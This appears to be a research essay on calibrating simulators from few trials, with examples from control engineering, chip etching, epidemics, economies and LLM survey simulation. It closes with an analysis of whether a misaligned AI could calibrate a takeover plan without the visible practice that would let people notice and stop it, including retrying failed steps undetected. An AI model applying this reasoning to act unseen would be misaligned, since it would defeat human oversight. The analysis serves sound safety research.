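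$$y_t=\theta u_t+\kappa u_t^3+e_t .$$

The sensitivity to $\kappa$ is $u_t^3$, so the information about $\kappa$ grows with the sixth power of the input. If every input is ten times smaller, the engineer needs a million times as many samples to measure $\kappa$ equally well, but only a hundred times as many for $\theta$.

Small trials can give no sign of saturation. A pump may deliver one extra litre per minute for each step on its dial, up to a maximum of 50 litres per minute. Trials at up to 20 litres per minute can measure the effect of each step very accurately without revealing the maximum.

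A tipping point is more dangerous because the system does not return when the push ends. Consider a reactor whose cooling removes 1 kilowatt for every degree by which it is warmer than its coolant. Its reaction produces

$$Q(T)=3.03\,e^{T/10}\ \text{kilowatts}$$

when it is $T$ degrees warmer than the coolant. At 5 degrees the heating and cooling balance. If something warms the reactor slightly, cooling increases faster than heating and the temperature falls back to 5 degrees. But above about 17.6 degrees the reaction produces more heat than the cooling can remove, and the temperature keeps rising.

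A second reactor also produces 5 kilowatts at 5 degrees, but only half a kilowatt more for each further degree, and it can never run away. If a trial warms both reactors by 1 degree, the first produces 5.53 kilowatts and the second 5.50. An engineer might miss this difference of half a per cent, or put it down to a slightly inaccurate sensor. But at 17.6 degrees, the first produces about 17.6 kilowatts and the second 11.3.

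Gentle trials can sometimes warn of a tipping point. If the engineer raises the reaction rate in stages, the first reactor's balance point climbs towards 10 degrees, and the reactor recovers more slowly from small disturbances at each stage. At 10 degrees it no longer recovers. Repeating the same small test at each stage would reveal this trend, but a test at the original rate would not show how far the reactor is from the tipping point. The warning also depends on a gradual approach, since a sudden loss of cooling could take the reactor past 17.6 degrees without warning.

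For rare events, making a trial longer helps more directly than making the disturbance stronger. If a fault occurs on average once a year, a one-week trial has about a 2 per cent chance of catching it. If the fault is equally likely on every run, 59 faultless runs are enough to show with 95 per cent confidence that its probability is below 5 per cent, but showing that it is below one in a thousand takes nearly 3,000. These bounds apply only to the conditions tested, since a seal that never leaks at low pressure may leak often at high pressure.

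### How feedback can hide a parameter

Engineers can avoid adding any disturbance by using the records a plant already keeps. Most of those records come from closed-loop operation, in which a controller adjusts the input in response to the measured output. Suppose the output's deviation from its setpoint follows

$$y_{t+1}=ay_t+bu_t+e_t$$

and the controller sets $u_t=-ky_t$. Substituting this into the first equation gives

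$$y_{t+1}=(a-bk)\,y_t+e_t .$$

The record can determine only the combination $a-bk$, however long it is. The table compares two plants that behave identically when $k=1$. Each entry is the factor by which the plant multiplies a deviation at each step, ignoring new disturbances.

| Controller gain | Plant with $a=0.9$, $b=0.5$ | Plant with $a=1.4$, $b=1.0$ |
|---|---|---|
| $k=1$ (as recorded) | 0.4 | 0.4 |
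| $k=0$ (switched off) | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| $k=3$ | −0.6 | −1.6 |

Without a controller, the first plant settles slowly, while deviations in the second grow by 40 per cent at every step. Raising the gain to 3 is safe for the first plant but causes growing oscillations in the second. An engineer with years of records at $k=1$ could not tell which plant had produced them.

Changing the gain for a while would separate them. At $k=0.5$, the first plant multiplies deviations by 0.65 and the second by 0.9. Setpoint changes also help, because they move the input in ways that the output did not determine. Even a delay in the controller can be enough. If it responds to the previous measurement, so that $u_t=-ky_{t-1}$, then

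$$y_{t+1}=ay_t-bk\,y_{t-1}+e_t,$$

and the record determines $a$ and $bk$ separately. The engineer can then divide by the known gain to find $b$. This last step requires knowing the controller. *Estimation of Heat Transfer Coefficient in Heat Exchangers from closed-loop data* (2025) gives an example in which two process parameters are identifiable in open loop, but not when the engineer has to identify the process and the controller together from closed-loop data.

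Hu and colleagues prove a general version of the delay result. If the controller is complex enough, or the delay long enough, compared with the model of the plant, one can identify the model from the plant's own noise, without a probe. In one of their simulated plants, three extra steps of delay made the model identifiable without a probe, but the estimates improved much faster once the researchers allowed a 2 per cent disturbance.

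Feedback can also make an estimate wrong, not just uncertain. Suppose each unit of heating warms a room by 1 degree, and the controller adds 2 units for every degree the room is below its setpoint. If a cold spell would cool the room by 3 degrees without added heating, the controller adds 2 units and the room settles 1 degree below the setpoint. In mild weather, the room settles above the setpoint and the controller reduces the heating. The records therefore show more heating when the room is colder, and an engineer who fits a straight line to them will conclude that each unit of heating cools the room by half a degree.

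The error arises because the weather affects both the temperature and, through the controller, the heating. If the engineer also makes random changes to the heating that vary four times as much as the effect of the weather, the fitted line gives 0.7 degrees of warming per unit. If they vary ten times as much, it gives 0.94.

A better method works with much smaller changes. The engineer records the random changes, calculates how strongly the temperature follows them, and divides that by how strongly the total heating follows them. The weather is unrelated to the random changes, so its effect averages out and the ratio approaches the true value of 1. Small changes still require long averaging, but they no longer bias the estimate.

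### What ordinary records contain

Bittencourt, Isaksson and colleagues (2015), in *An Algorithm for Finding Process Identification Intervals from Normal Operating Data*, searched 37 months of records from a chemical plant for data that could be used to model its processes. The records held about 1.15 billion samples from 195 control loops. The program looked for intervals in which the output responded after someone changed a setpoint or changed the input by hand. It also tested whether past inputs helped to predict the output, since an outside disturbance can move the output while the input hardly changes.

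It marked about 1.45 per cent of the samples as potentially useful. These included every known identification experiment in the records, and models fitted to the marked intervals were very similar to those the plant's engineers had built from the experiments. Almost all the marked samples came from flow loops, because operators often changed the setpoints of those loops. The plant's 50 temperature loops produced only 113 marked intervals in more than three years, fewer than one per loop per year.

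The program ignored periods when the controller was holding a constant setpoint. Bittencourt and colleagues explain that the usual industrial controllers are too simple for anyone to identify a detailed model from noise alone. They had found that such periods very rarely gave useful results, even with simple models. Good control makes the problem worse because it removes the output variation an engineer needs.

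Outside disturbances can replace setpoint changes if they are large enough. *Closed Loop Load Model Identification Using Small Disturbance Data* (2019) considers this for models of how electrical loads respond to the power grid. The feedback through the grid is complex enough for identification, but the estimates are accurate only if outside disturbances are large compared with the load's own random variation. Those in normal operation are generally too small.

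One advantage of long records over gentle trials is that they may include breakdowns and emergency shutdowns that no manager would allow as an experiment. These events can take a plant past thresholds it normally stays well below. But several things usually change at once in an emergency. A power cut that stops the cooling pumps may also stop the pumps that feed the reactor, so the record would not show how hot the reactor would have become if only the cooling had failed.

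## Calibrating models of factories, epidemics, economies and people

Simulators of robots are relatively easy to calibrate because engineers know the laws of motion that robots obey and can repeat a trial many times. Chip factories offer some of the same advantages. Epidemics and economies offer fewer, because their laws are less certain, nobody can rerun them, and people may change their behaviour in response to what happens.

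### Trenches in silicon

The Bosch process cuts deep trenches in silicon by switching every few seconds between a plasma that etches the silicon and one that coats the walls with a protective polymer. Engineers measure a trench by imaging its cross-section with an electron microscope, which is expensive. In *Real-to-Sim Calibration of Bosch Etching Simulators with Few-Shot XSEM Data*, Jia, Shah and colleagues (2026) calibrated a simulator of the process for two recipes, which are fixed sets of gas flows, pressures and power settings. They used 20 images for one recipe and 21 for the other.

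The simulator already contained a model of how particles reach the silicon and react with it. The team treated the flows of ions and of neutral particles in each of four stages as unknown, which gave eight numbers to fit. Each image supplied two measurements, the depth of the trench and the angle of its walls. For the first recipe, the team fitted these numbers to 12 images and kept the other 8 for testing.

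The search tried six sets of values in each round. A language model proposed three after receiving the current errors and some notes on the physics. A fast statistical model, trained on the simulator's earlier runs, proposed two, and the last was a random change to the best values so far. After ten rounds, the fitting error was 0.40, on a scale where 1 could mean a 10 per cent error in depth together with a 2-degree error in angle. With random changes alone, the error was 1.86. Without the statistical model it was 0.77, and without the language model it was 0.97. Each version started from the same random seed, so the comparison does not show how much luck affected the results.

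On the images kept for testing, calibration made a large difference:

| | Recipe 1 | Recipe 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Depth error before calibration | 85.4% | 81.7% |
| Depth error after calibration | 2.5% | 0.8% |
| Angle error after calibration | 0.85° | 0.83° |

The team also varied the number of images used for fitting. With six images, the depth error averaged 4.3 micrometres (µm) on new trenches, which were between 7 and 47 µm deep. The error fell to 1.4 µm with eight images and 0.6 µm with ten, and four more images reduced it only slightly.

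These results show that a few images can repair a badly wrong simulator, but an engineer might have predicted the test trenches equally well without a simulator. In the first recipe, the test trenches had the same numbers of etching cycles as the trenches used for fitting, and differed mostly in the width of the opening. For the published measurements, drawing a straight line through the depths of the fitting trenches for each number of cycles predicts the test depths with an average error of about 0.5 µm, compared with 0.78 µm for the simulator. Guessing the average wall angle every time gives an error of about 0.75 degrees, also slightly better than the simulator's. Jia and colleagues did not make these comparisons. When they used a different language model in the search, the simulator's depth error fell to 0.30 µm, but its angle error rose to 1.14 degrees.

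The simulator should be more useful where there are no measurements nearby, such as for a much deeper trench or a new recipe. The experiment did not test this, because the team fitted the eight numbers again for the second recipe. The best values for these particle flows may change with the gas pressure and power, unlike a robot's mass, which stays the same when the robot changes tasks.

### Epidemics that begin alike

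The standard model of an epidemic divides people into those who can still catch the disease, those who are infectious, and those who have recovered and are immune. If $S$ and $I$ are the fractions of the population in the first two groups, then

$$\frac{dS}{dt}=-\beta SI,\qquad \frac{dI}{dt}=\beta SI-\gamma I .$$

The parameter $\beta$ describes how readily the disease spreads, and $1/\gamma$ is the average time a person stays infectious. At the start almost everyone is susceptible, so $S$ is close to 1 and the number of infectious people grows in proportion to $e^{(\beta-\gamma)t}$. Early data therefore determine the difference $\beta-\gamma$ but not the two parameters separately. The later course of the epidemic depends on their ratio, $R_0=\beta/\gamma$, the number of people an infectious person would infect in a fully susceptible population.

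In the table, all four diseases have $\beta-\gamma=0.1$ per day, so the number of infectious people doubles every seven days at first.

| Average infectious period | $R_0$ | Infectious at the peak | Infected by the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 1.2 | 1.5% | 31% |
| 5 days | 1.5 | 6% | 58% |
| 10 days | 2 | 15% | 80% |
| 20 days | 3 | 30% | 94% |

Once 1 per cent of the population has caught the disease, the growth rate has fallen to 0.094 per day in the first row and 0.0985 in the last. Ordinary variation in daily case counts could easily hide that difference, even though the first epidemic will infect less than a third of the population and the last will infect almost everyone.

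Hydrologists have the same difficulty with models of rivers and call this equifinality. Many sets of parameters reproduce the available data about equally well but lead to different predictions about something else, such as the future. Robotics engineers can often tell these sets apart with a different test, such as having the robot lift the box it has been pushing. Epidemiologists can do something similar by following individual patients to measure how long they stay infectious.

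In *Lack of practical identifiability may hamper reliable predictions in COVID-19 epidemic models*, Gallo, Frasca and colleagues (2022) used Italian data to document the problem. Their model had nine groups of people, but the official records covered only four: people isolating at home, people in hospital, detected cases who had recovered, and the dead. The team ran a fitting program from 500 random starting points and kept the 40 sets of parameters that matched the records to within 1.4 per cent. All 40 gave nearly the same curves for the four recorded groups, but widely different numbers of undetected infections. Gallo and colleagues conclude that this makes it questionable to use the model to choose policies.

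Undetected infections also affect forecasts. Suppose $R_0$ is 2 and infection gives lasting immunity. If 10 per cent of people have had the disease, each new case infects 1.8 others on average, and the epidemic keeps growing. If 50 per cent have had it, mostly without anyone noticing, each new case infects one other on average, and the epidemic stops growing.

A Bayesian posterior does not necessarily solve the problem. Gallo and colleagues tested a simpler model on artificial data, for which they knew the true number of infections without symptoms. Ordinary least squares greatly overestimated that number, and a Bayesian method greatly underestimated it, though both fits matched the recorded groups well. With the parameter values in this test, a small change in the recorded curves could come with a change up to 29 times as large in the unrecorded curves. With other values and a different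 choice of unknowns, the maximum ratio was about 5.

Gallo and colleagues prove that measuring another group, or learning one parameter from a separate source, can only help. Adding realistic detail to the model can hurt. *On Parameter Identifiability in Network-Based Epidemic Models* describes earlier work by Roosa and Chowell, who found that estimates of $R_0$ were more uncertain in models with more parameters, even though the data could still determine $R_0$ in principle.

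Case, Young and Hébert-Dufresne (2023) found in *Accurately summarizing an outbreak using epidemiological models takes time* that counts of infectious people often give poor estimates of $R_0$ and an outbreak's final size, but better estimates of its initial growth rate and the height and timing of its peak.

### Economies with one history

An agent-based model of an economy simulates many households and firms, each following rules for decisions such as when to spend, hire or change prices. Usually no formula links these rules to growth or unemployment, so economists run the model with many parameter values and look for those whose results resemble real statistics. Each run can be slow, and chance events make runs differ even with the same parameters. Some economists therefore train a fast statistical model to predict the results and choose which values to try next, much as Jia and colleagues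 did for etching.

*Navigating through Economic Complexity (2024)* reports that both agent-based models and the equation-based models common at central banks are "sloppy", meaning that a few combinations of parameters, typically two or three, account for most of the change in a model's behaviour, while many others hardly affect it. Researchers find these combinations from the eigenvectors of a Hessian matrix, much as QOED used the eigenvectors of the Fisher information matrix for robots.

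Sloppiness makes a model easier to fit, because the search has only a few important combinations to get right. But a combination that hardly affects the past may matter a great deal after a shock. Suppose 2 per cent of workers lose their jobs each month and 38 per cent of unemployed people find one. Unemployment settles where the two flows balance, at

$$\frac{0.02}{0.02+0.38}=5\%.$$

If both rates were twice as high, unemployment would still settle at 5 per cent, so its average in a calm period could not distinguish the two economies. If a crisis raised unemployment to 10 per cent and then passed, three months later unemployment would be 6.1 per cent in the first economy and almost back to 5 per cent in the second. Data on individual workers' moves in and out of jobs would tell them apart without a crisis.

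In Mark-0, an agent-based model of an economy, the parameter combinations that most affect the output point towards nearby phase transitions, where a small change in parameters produces a very different kind of economy. An economist still has to decide whether the real economy has the same transitions, and data from calm years may not help much.

Forecasting is a stricter test of a model than matching past statistics, but an economy provides few independent tests. Thirty years of quarterly data contain only 120 observations and perhaps three or four recessions, and neighbouring quarters tend to be alike. If an economist tries many versions of a model and keeps the one that best predicts the latest recession, that recession has become part of the calibration data. The economist may then have to wait years for another recession to test the model on, whereas a roboticist can run a new trial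 the next day.

### When people respond to the policy

Even a model that forecasts well may fail when a government uses it to choose a policy. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that people's decisions depend partly on the policies they expect. A new policy can change those decisions, and so change the parameters that economists estimated from past behaviour. This argument is known as the Lucas critique.

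Suppose unemployment $U$ falls only when inflation $\pi$ is higher than people expected, according to

$$U=5-0.5\,(\pi-\pi^{e}),$$

where $\pi^e$ is expected inflation and all the numbers are percentages. For many years people expect 2 per cent, while actual inflation varies a little around that value. The data then lie on the line $U=6-0.5\pi$. An economist who fits this line will predict that raising inflation permanently to 6 per cent would cut unemployment to 3 per cent. It may do so at first, but once people come to expect 6 per cent, unemployment returns to 5.

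More data from the years of 2 per cent inflation would not reveal the mistake, because expectations did not change in that period. The economist needs a model of how people form expectations, and data from a period when expectations changed. The line, like the simulator that assumed constant friction, predicts well only under the conditions that produced the data.

A pilot scheme can provide some of the missing evidence, but people may respond differently to the full policy. A family might save a subsidy that lasts six months, whereas a parent might work fewer hours if the subsidy were permanent. If only one town receives the subsidy, the pilot will also miss any effect on national wages and prices.

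People respond to epidemics too. Gallo and colleagues' model of the outbreak in Italy let the transmission rates change whenever the government changed its containment measures. Such a model can fit the effects of past restrictions, but data from before a new restriction do not determine the transmission rate after it. Many people also become more careful without being told. Suppose contacts fall by 1 per cent for every daily death per million people. At one daily death per million, the effect is too small to notice, so fitting a model to the first weeks of data would probably not reveal it. But if $R_0$ is 1.4, the same response stops the epidemic growing at about 29 daily deaths per million, even if nearly everyone is still susceptible.

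*Parameter estimation in behavioral epidemic models with endogenous societal risk-response* reports that only a few models combining disease and behaviour used real data before the COVID-19 pandemic. Many more did afterwards, but its authors knew of no study that had examined whether the data could identify the parameters.

### Simulated survey respondents

Researchers can use language models to simulate people without writing rules for their behaviour. They give the model a description of a person, such as a 45-year-old nurse with two children, and ask it to answer a survey question as that person would. The model can produce thousands of answers cheaply, but their average may still be wrong, and generating more answers does not correct the error.

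Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, measured this limitation. Suppose 40 per cent of people support a proposal but the simulated answers average 60 per cent. The usual 95 per cent confidence interval extends 20 points each way with 23 simulated answers, just reaching the true figure, but only 3 points with 1,000, which excludes it. The team used questions with known human answers to find the largest number of simulated answers for which such intervals were reliable. From this they estimated how many human respondents each language model was worth.

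For opinion questions, the best of eight models, GPT-4o, was about as informative as a random sample of 58 people. A sample of that size has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points on a yes-or-no question. For predicting whether pupils would answer mathematics questions correctly, every model was equivalent to about 20 pupils or fewer. These estimates required a lot of human data. The opinion test used 385 questions with at least 400 human answers each, and its estimate applies to a new question only if that question resembles the ones tested.

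A small human sample can correct the average directly. In prediction-powered inference, the researcher asks $n$ people the question and also has the language model predict their answers. If $Y_i$ is person $i$'s answer and $f(X_i)$ is the prediction from that person's description, the corrected estimate is

$$\hat\mu=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}f(\tilde X_j)+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(Y_i-f(X_i)\bigr),$$

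where $\tilde X_j$ describes one of $N$ other people, usually from a census or a large survey. For example, suppose the model predicts 60 per cent support in the whole population. Among 100 people in the human sample, it predicts 58 per cent but only 45 per cent actually support the proposal. The correction is −13 points, and the estimate becomes 47 per cent. Unlike the discrepancy term for a physical simulator, this correction is a single average, so the researcher does not have to assume how the error varies from one condition to another.

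*Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (Krsteski, Russo and colleagues, 2025) corrected simulated survey answers using 100 human answers to each of three questions, about diet, living standards and the Supreme Court. The correction reduced the average errors of four simulation methods from between 35 and 86 per cent to between 3 and 5 per cent.

But 100 randomly chosen people give an unbiased estimate without any simulation, so most of the improvement came from them. The simulation added precision equivalent to adding between 1 and 14 human respondents, depending on the question and the method.

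Even this benefit required giving the predictions a low weight, between 5 and 30 per cent on average. At full weight, the correction made the estimates less precise than the human answers alone, so 100 people gave only as much precision as 57 to 68 would have without it. This happens when the predictions vary a lot but are only weakly related to real answers, because subtracting them then adds noise.

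In the diet survey, the correction reduced the error for six of the seven groups examined, but raised it from 4.6 to 7.3 per cent for women, because a single adjustment for the whole population moved their average the wrong way. The individual simulated answers stayed as biased as before, since the method corrects only the average.

Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, tested the approach on 83 questions from two large American surveys. The best language-model predictions improved estimates of averages as much as adding 2.6 per cent more respondents to a health survey and 2.8 per cent more to an opinion survey. The opinion survey had 3,544 respondents, so its gain was equivalent to about 100 extra interviews. Conventional statistical models trained on earlier surveys did better, with gains of about 7 to 12 per cent, but their advantage depends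 on having past answers to the same question. For people's ratings of their own health, a conventional model needed about 1,000 training answers to match GPT-5 mini, which needed none.

The gains were usually smaller for estimates of how one characteristic relates to another, such as the link between education and an opinion after allowing for age. Wei and Zhu also warn that the correction can be unstable when the human sample is very small, and that it does not help if the people who agree to take part differ from those who refuse. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users? (2026)* gives no universal minimum for the number of human answers, because the number needed depends on the response rate, how much the answers vary and which group the researcher wants to study.

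The language models that Huang, Krsteski, Wei and their co-authors tested all date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may predict people better. But the correction would still apply to only one question at a time. A researcher who learns that a language model overstates support for one proposal by 13 points still knows little about its error on the next, whereas a puck's friction coefficient, once measured, helps to predict many different shots. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys (2026)* therefore treats each question as a separate quantity to estimate, and studies how to divide a limited number of human respondents among them.

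### What makes a system easy to calibrate

The table compares these systems with the robots.

| System | Are its laws known? | Can one repeat the trial? | Does it react to being studied or managed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot and object | Mostly | Yes | No |
| Plasma etching | Partly | Yes, at some expense | No |
| Epidemic | Partly | No, each outbreak differs | Yes, people avoid infection |
| National economy | Disputed | No | Yes, people adapt to policy |
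| Survey answers | No | Yes, with new respondents | Sometimes, through the wording or setting |

Known laws matter most when a prediction goes far beyond the trials. Straight-line fits predicted trenches similar to those already measured about as well as a physical simulator did, but predicting one ten times as deep would require knowing how the process changes with depth. Repeated trials can make up for a lack of known laws when the question stays the same. Pollsters have no equation for public opinion, but they can ask a thousand people. A government considering an untried policy has neither a reliable law nor repeated trials.

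As with the robots, the number of unknown parameters alone is a poor guide to how hard a model is to calibrate. A simple epidemic model has just two main parameters, but early case counts may not be enough to estimate each one separately. A better guide is how many combinations of parameters affect the prediction, and whether an affordable trial would reveal them.

A system that reacts can still be easy to calibrate if it always reacts in the same way. A thermostat responds to temperature by a fixed rule, which an engineer can include in the simulator. But people can change how they respond when they learn about a policy or forecast, and an adversary may do so specifically to defeat a plan. If a correct model forecasts a severe epidemic and the warning persuades people to stay at home, fewer of them will fall ill than the model predicted.

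## Whether a few trials could replace visible trial and error by a misaligned AI

The optimists' argument that a misaligned AI would have to practise an ambitious plan, and that people would see it practising, has four premises:

1. Existing data lack some of the facts on which the plan depends.
2. The AI can learn those facts only by repeatedly attempting the plan, or large parts of it.
3. People would notice the attempts and realise what they were for.
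4. People would then have the time and the means to stop the AI.

Calibration mainly casts doubt on the second premise, because a few trials that look nothing like the final task can supply missing facts. But people might catch an AI during its first trial, so the third premise needs separate evidence.

### Why an AI might need long practice

*Contra EY*, a 2022 post on the forum LessWrong, bases the argument on the history of technology. It responds to Eliezer Yudkowsky ("EY"), who had described an AI that designs microscopic machines, tricks someone into making the first of them and defeats humanity in a single surprise attack. The post argues that inventors have never produced anything so new without decades of work. By its count, the Wright brothers took four years to build a working aeroplane, and mass production took another 23. LED lighting took at least 30 years to become commercially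 useful. Lockheed designed and built a jet fighter in 143 days during the Second World War, but it could draw on decades of experience with aircraft. The author expects an AI to need at least 30 years before it could do without human workers, however clever it was.

These dates reflect more than the time needed to learn. One commenter on the post points out that some inventions, such as the submarine, progressed slowly because few people urgently needed them, and others because better materials were not yet available. The time taken to reach mass production may also be irrelevant to an AI that needs only one working machine. And an AI would start with everything that engineers have published, so its project might resemble the jet fighter more than the first aeroplane, depending on how much of that knowledge applies to the new machine.

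The journalist Timothy B. Lee makes a narrower argument in Understanding AI's *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence*. He is answering people who expect AI to master real-world problems by practising against itself, as AlphaZero did with chess. He argues that a simulated rocket launch, unlike a simulated chess game, is a different and probably easier problem than the real thing, and that making it realistic takes real data. A government planning an invasion could not hold practice invasions to calibrate its war games, and an AI could not deduce the other side's troop numbers or morale from first principles.

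The rocket example illustrates structural error. Fuel can slosh in its tank and push a rocket off course. Engineers who have not thought of this will probably leave it out of both the design and the simulator, so practising in the simulator will not reveal the omission. The invasion example supports the optimists less strongly, because spies can count troops without a practice invasion. Likewise, an AI's plan may depend on a missing fact that the AI can learn without attempting the plan.

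Limits on computing are another reason to expect experiments. Physicists know the equation that governs the electrons in a solid, but they cannot solve it exactly for most materials, so they use approximations. Computing time grows with the cube of the number of electrons for one common approximation, and with roughly the fourth power for a more accurate one. If the first takes a minute for 100 electrons and the second takes 100 minutes, then for 10,000 electrons they would take about two years and about 19,000 years.

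Better algorithms could shorten these times, and a measurement can often replace the calculation. Kang and colleagues pulled a slingshot's rubber band once and fitted five parameters, rather than calculating its behaviour from its molecules. Slow calculations lead to long trial and error only if each new material or design needs its own measurements.

### Waymo since Lee's essay

Lee's main example was the robotaxi company Waymo, which in 2021 reported 20 million miles of driving on real roads and 20 billion in simulation. When he wrote, its driverless service did not use freeways, and its cars had trouble with unusual traffic and directions from police officers. He noted that many of these situations are hard to simulate, since simulating a police officer realistically requires simulating a mind as well as a body.

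Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025 (Holt 2026, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*) but paused them in May 2026 after several cars drove into sections closed for construction. After updating its software and testing it in simulation and by other means (*Waymo merges back onto Phoenix freeways after software fix*), the company resumed freeway rides in Phoenix on 29 July. By early September the service was open in 14 cities (Compton 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). State data show about 1.5 million driverless rides in California that month (Hubbard 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

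The cars also appear safer than human drivers where they operate. By the company's own figures, Waymo's cars had 82 per cent fewer crashes with injuries, and 95 per cent fewer with serious injuries or deaths, over more than 270 million driverless miles to the end of June 2026. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts caution that the cars drive only on pre-mapped urban roads. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found a crash rate 76 per cent below that of human drivers in Phoenix, but warned that differences in reporting make such comparisons difficult. Emergencies and large events remain a weakness. SFist's *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (2026) says that disabled Waymos probably contributed to heavy congestion in San Francisco on 4 July.

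Lee was therefore too pessimistic if he expected the difficulty of simulating people to keep Waymo's driving below human standards. But the improvement came with far more real driving. In February 2026, Waymo (2026) reported nearly 200 million driverless miles, alongside billions of simulated ones, and introduced a new simulator that builds on a model trained on a very large video collection. Waymo says the simulator can explore situations its cars have never encountered, as The Decoder reports. Three months later, the cars were driving into construction zones on public roads, though the company has not said whether the new simulator had covered such zones.

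A robotaxi company needs more evidence than someone who has to succeed only once, because it must avoid rare crashes over millions of journeys. But Waymo could withdraw its cars from freeways, correct the fault and try again two months later, whereas a hostile AI might not get a second attempt.

### Whether practice gives more than information

*Hands-On Experience Is Not Magic*, another post on LessWrong, attacks the premise that an AI must learn by attempting its plan. Its author describes a skill as knowledge of which action tends to achieve a given goal in a given environment. Someone who fully understood the environment could work out the action without practice. In the notation used for robots, the best policy for parameters $\xi$ is

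$$\theta^*(\xi)=\arg\max_{\theta}J(\theta,\xi),$$

and nothing on the right-hand side refers to a real trial. Given enough computing time, real trials are useful only for finding $\xi$ and for checking that the simulator's equations are right.

Someone who has just learned the rules of noughts and crosses can see that the centre is a good opening move without playing a game. In a reply to a comment, the author says that engineers could likewise, in principle, learn enough from small experiments, including some that don't involve rockets, to build a rocket correctly on the first attempt. They rarely work this way because it usually costs too much.

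Sloshing fuel shows how this might work, and where it might fail. For tanks of the same shape, filled to the same proportion, the frequency of sloshing follows

$$f\propto\sqrt{\frac{a}{L}},$$

where $L$ is the width of the tank and $a$ is the acceleration that presses the fuel towards the bottom. A model tank one-tenth as wide therefore sloshes about 3.2 times as fast as the full-sized one under the same acceleration. An engineer can measure the frequency on a bench and convert it. But friction within the liquid has more effect in a small tank, so the same test could suggest that sloshing dies away faster than it really does. The engineer also has to think of testing for sloshing in the first place.

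One commenter on the post answers with the example of an unfamiliar, worn pinball table. No AI could play it like an expert after seeing only a photograph, because the photograph would not show hidden flaws in the bumpers or small irregularities in the surface. The AI would need a few games, or other measurements of the table, but not the thousands of games that a person needs. A camera could follow the ball as it crossed the table in several directions and hit each bumper at different speeds and angles.

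The author replies that an AI could use such measurements without practicing the game, and that the commenter seems to agree. The author also thinks that new technology depends less than pinball does on the peculiarities of one object, and more on the laws of physics, which leave traces in every kind of data. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, found patterns in existing data that people had not managed to extract.

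In practice, they disagree about how much can be learned from existing data. AlphaFold is good evidence that scientists had not learned all they could from their data, but it was trained on structures that laboratories had already measured. *Contra EY* adds that the version available in 2022 predicted one stable shape for each protein, although proteins change shape in different conditions. Another commenter on *Hands-On Experience Is Not Magic* notes that researchers already use machine learning to select promising drugs, but most candidates still fail, usually in studies of rats and mice.

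Pinball also shows why extra information can bring little benefit. Suppose that each bounce multiplies a small error in the ball's position by five. An error of a thousandth of a millimetre grows to more than a centimetre in six bounces. Measuring the starting position a thousand times more accurately would extend the prediction by only about four bounces. Weather forecasts have a similar problem. In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Sotala accepts that such limits are real but argues that people may be far from them.

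A pinball player needs only a rough prediction of the next few bounces, because they can use the flippers to correct the ball's path whenever it comes back. An AI that could adjust its plan along the way would likewise need a less accurate simulator than one that had to decide everything at the start.

### The premises against the calibration record

The robotics experiments partly support the claim that existing data are not enough. Memmel and colleagues' robot needed a real trial to balance the rod, but Dowdy and Chagas Vaz's robot walked without one, probably because a walking robot can correct its mistakes as it goes.

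The record is stronger evidence against the claim that an AI must repeatedly attempt its plan to get the knowledge it lacks. The rod-balancing robot needed only one episode, in which it pushed the rod without trying to balance it. Its engineers had given it a lot of knowledge beforehand, but an AI might get similar help from textbooks if its plan relied on familiar machinery.

Even after calibration, the robot failed in three of its nine attempts. That is a respectable result for an experiment but a poor one for a plan that allows only one attempt. Suppose that a plan has ten steps, each with a 90 per cent chance of success, and that any failure ruins it. If the steps are independent, the whole plan has a chance of

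$$0.9^{10}\approx 0.35 .$$

If the AI could retry each failed step once, with the same chance of success and without alerting anyone, each step would have a 99 per cent chance of succeeding and the whole plan about a 90 per cent chance. Without retries, the AI would need a success rate of about 99 per cent on each step to match that. Confirming such a rate for one step, with 95 per cent confidence, would take 299 test runs without a failure.

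An AI could skip those tests by trusting its simulator, and it might accept that risk if it had little to lose. But if it expected people to shut it down after a failure, it would have a strong reason to test the plan first. A few trials may be enough to make a plan likely to work, but showing that it is reliable takes many more.

Calibration also doesn't shorten the time needed to build things. *Contra EY* quotes a commenter who points out that even highly automated factories rely on people to bring in materials and finish products, and that their machines need physical changes to make something new. Even with the right machinery in place, computer chips take about 14 to 24 weeks to make. People might therefore have months to notice a new factory, even if the AI needed only a day of trials to design it. They would have less time if the plan could use existing equipment with few changes.

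### Where a few trials could be enough

A few trials can replace long practice most easily when the engineer already has equations of the right form and only a few unknown quantities affect the result. A safe trial must also be able to reveal those quantities, and they must stay the same until the AI acts. The plan must then work despite the remaining error or allow corrections along the way.

Good feedback can partly make up for failing to meet the other conditions. Suppose an AI wants to move something 10 metres and believes that each unit of effort moves it 1 metre, when the true distance is 0.7 metres. A single push of 10 units leaves it 3 metres short. If the AI measures the remaining distance after each push and tries again, still using the wrong value, a second push reduces the error to 0.9 metres and a third to 0.27. Repeated correction works only if an early error does no lasting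 damage and does not provoke anyone to interfere.

The table gives rough judgements for three broad kinds of undertaking.

| Condition | Mechanical engineering | New molecular technology | Moving institutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equations of the right form | Usually available | Basic laws available, but practical approximations may fail | Mostly unavailable |
| Few important unknowns | Often | Depends on how similar the new design is to known ones | Unlikely |
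| Safe trials that reveal them | Often, except at extreme loads | Often for parts, less often for a whole system | Often for individuals, rarely for a whole institution |
| Stable behaviour | Yes, apart from wear and damage | Yes, in controlled conditions | No, because people react |
| Tolerance or correction | Often possible | Varies with the process | Possible until people become suspicious |

Mechanical engineering comes closest to the robot experiments. An engineer can weigh a part, test a motor on a bench and combine the results in a simulator. The main danger is unexpected interactions between parts, such as a valve and a pipe that each pass their own tests but vibrate together once connected. An AI designing an ordinary machine might need few trials of the whole machine, but there would be more chances for structural error with the first machine of its kind.

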